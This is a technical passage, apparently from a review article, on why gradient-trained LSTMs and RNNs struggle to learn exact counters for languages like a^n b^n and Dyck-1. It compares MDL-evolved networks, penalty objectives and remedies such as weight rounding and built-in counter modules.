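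The other explanation is that short training strings put very little pressure on the gates to saturate further, even if the objective has no fault. Under the half-step rule, any constant forget gate above about 0.9989 is accurate enough for every string up to n = 21. Raising the gate's input from 10 to 12 would nearly triple the counter's reach, but it would change the final count by less than 0.02 of a step at n = 21 and by less than 0.0002 at n = 2. Fewer than one string in a thousand has an n of 21 or more, so the improvement barely lowers the loss.

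The sigmoid weakens the signal further because its slope shrinks along with the leak. At an input of 10, the slope is about 0.00005. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, enlarges small gradients, but also their random variation. This is consistent with El-Naggar and colleagues' 2022 finding that saturation was rare. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in attention models trained to count. The models learned large weights, but it seemed hard for gradient descent to coordinate them well enough to reach the saturation that counting requires.

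Once the gates have saturated, the same flatness helps keep them saturated. In 32-bit arithmetic, the slopes of the sigmoid and the tanh at 127 are exactly zero. If someone trained the hand-built LSTM further on cross-entropy alone, its forget gate and its steps of +1 and −1 would therefore receive no gradient. Training could still change the counter's starting value and the output layer. An L1 or L2 penalty acts on the weights directly, so it would slowly undo the saturation.

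Two peephole LSTMs trained by Fun and colleagues were still correct at n = 100,000, which is evidence against the claim that gradient training cannot reach an exact counter. A peephole with a positive weight feeds the count into the forget gate, so a rising count could push the gate toward 1 and stop the cell from losing part of its count. Whether those two networks worked this way is unknown.

### Networks evolved for a short description

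The MDL objective has no useful gradient, because the length of a fraction jumps as the weight changes. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) therefore used a genetic algorithm instead of gradient descent. The algorithm evolved 125,000 networks, divided into 250 separate groups, for 25,000 generations. In each round it compared two networks, discarded the one with the longer description and replaced it with a mutated copy of a winner. A mutation could change a weight or an activation function, or add or remove units and connections.

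From 500 strings with n up to 22, this search found a network for a^n b^n with one hidden unit that counts. The unit feeds its own value back to itself with a weight of 1. A bias subtracts 1 at every symbol, and each a adds 2, so the count rises by 1 for an a and falls by 1 for a b. The output units work as follows:

| After | Count | Output for a | Output for b | Output for the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
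| the k-th a | k | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 |
| a b, with a's still unmatched | above 0 | below 0 | 1 | 0.0000003 |
| the last b | 0 | below 0 | 0 | 0.0000003 |

The network turns its outputs into probabilities by replacing negative ones with zero and dividing the rest by their sum. After an a, this gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. After the last b, only the tiny output for the end of the string is positive, so its probability becomes 1. Lan, Geyer and colleagues followed every step this way and proved that the network's probabilities are correct to within one part in a million for every n.

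The search also found an exact counter for Dyck-1, and a proof shows that it always tracks correctly whether a bracket is open. The network still doesn't match the true distribution, because it makes an opening bracket less likely as the depth grows, while the process that generated the training data kept that probability at 0.3.

With only 100 training strings, the search failed on Dyck-1, and it never fully solved a^n b^n c^n d^n. On Dyck-2, it ended with a network whose description was longer than that of a hand-built one, so it missed a solution that scored better on the objective.

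Lan, Geyer and colleagues compared these networks with ordinary RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs in 84 configurations. The best of the ordinary networks on a^n b^n scored 99.8%, which is again consistent with one mistake on every string. But the comparison changes several things at once. The evolved networks had a different objective and search method, and they could also use linear units, which keep a count without saturating, and step functions, which compare it with a sharp threshold.

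### Starting from the exact solution

In 2025, Abudy and colleagues isolated the effect of the objective by putting an exact network into the starting population of a genetic algorithm and changing only the penalty. The figures measure how far the final network's cross-entropy on test strings was above the theoretical optimum.

| Penalty | a^n b^n | Dyck-1 |
|---|---|---|
| MDL | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| L1 | 0.2% | 7.5% |
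| L2 | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| None, with a limit on size | 13.0% | 15.1% |

The search and the building blocks were the same in every row, so the difference must come from the objective or from chance, since each figure comes from a single random seed. When mutations could change only the weights, the gaps on a^n b^n shrank to 0.2% or less for every penalty, so most of the gaps there came from letting mutations change the architecture.

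Another experiment started gradient descent from exact weights, for the three languages whose exact networks have usable gradients. It ran for 1,000 epochs without MDL, which gradient descent cannot optimise.

| Test gap from the optimum | a^n b^n | a^n b^n c^n | Dyck-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| no penalty | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| L1 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| L2 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 4.4% |

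Training moved the network away from the exact solution under every objective. Abudy and colleagues take this as evidence that the exact solutions are not even local minima of the usual objectives. But without a penalty the drift was tiny, and it could come entirely from fitting the sample's frequencies.

The test cannot show whether the counter broke, because it weights each string by its probability, and a string with n = 100 has a probability of about 10^−16 under this process. A network that failed on every string from n = 100 onward would not score measurably worse. The ReLU networks that started from exact weights are better evidence, because El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues tested them on 1,000 symbols. Abudy and colleagues used small networks of freely connected units, so their result does not apply directly to an LSTM, whose saturated gates receive no gradient from the cross-entropy.

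### What might help

Longer training has helped little. In the experiment with 3,360 configurations, the best network trained without early stopping or penalties had a lower loss than the early-stopped one but counted worse.

Longer training strings help, as the linear cells show. For a leaky counter, the largest leak that goes undetected is about 0.5/n², where n is the longest count in training, so doubling n cuts this limit to a quarter. Ruling out every leaky forget gate in 32-bit arithmetic would require strings with n of about 2,900. Even then, training still has to find weights that meet the limit, and long strings make each epoch slower.

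Another option is to start from better weights, which one recent approach finds by first training the network on many languages. The original study found that such a network matched a Bayesian learner, judging by the 25 most frequent strings of each language. For a^n b^n, those strings normally stop at n = 25, which is short enough for a rough counter to pass. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) tested the network on a^n b^n for every n from 1 to 1,000 and found substantial gaps between it and the Bayesian learner.

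El-Naggar also tried rounding the weights to whole numbers after training, which repairs a network only if its weights are already close to the exact ones. In a larger ReLU network for Dyck-1 that began with exact weights and trained on cross-entropy, rounding raised accuracy on long strings from 52.3% to 92.8%. When she added random noise of up to 0.2 to the exact weights and trained with clipped outputs, rounding raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. This result was almost guaranteed, because a whole number shifted by 0.2 rounds back to itself. Rounding did not improve linear cells that started from random weights.

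In an LSTM, one would round the gates instead of the weights. Rounding a forget gate of 0.9999 to 1 would stop the leak but not fix any step mismatch, so the steps would have to be rounded too.

The most direct remedy is to build the counter into the network. El-Naggar designed a module that holds a non-negative whole number and raises or lowers it by one, so the network has to learn only when to count. Since whole-number steps have no gradient, she supplied artificial gradients so that the surrounding network could learn by backpropagation. Networks with this module did better than the standard ones.

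More detailed supervision may also matter. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), simple RNNs and GRUs learned binary addition from the recorded steps of an expert procedure, on numbers of at most three digits. After a million updates, they matched the expert at lengths up to 5,000, the longest tested. Choosing the next step probably requires only a finite set of states, which, unlike a growing count, fit within the range of a tanh.
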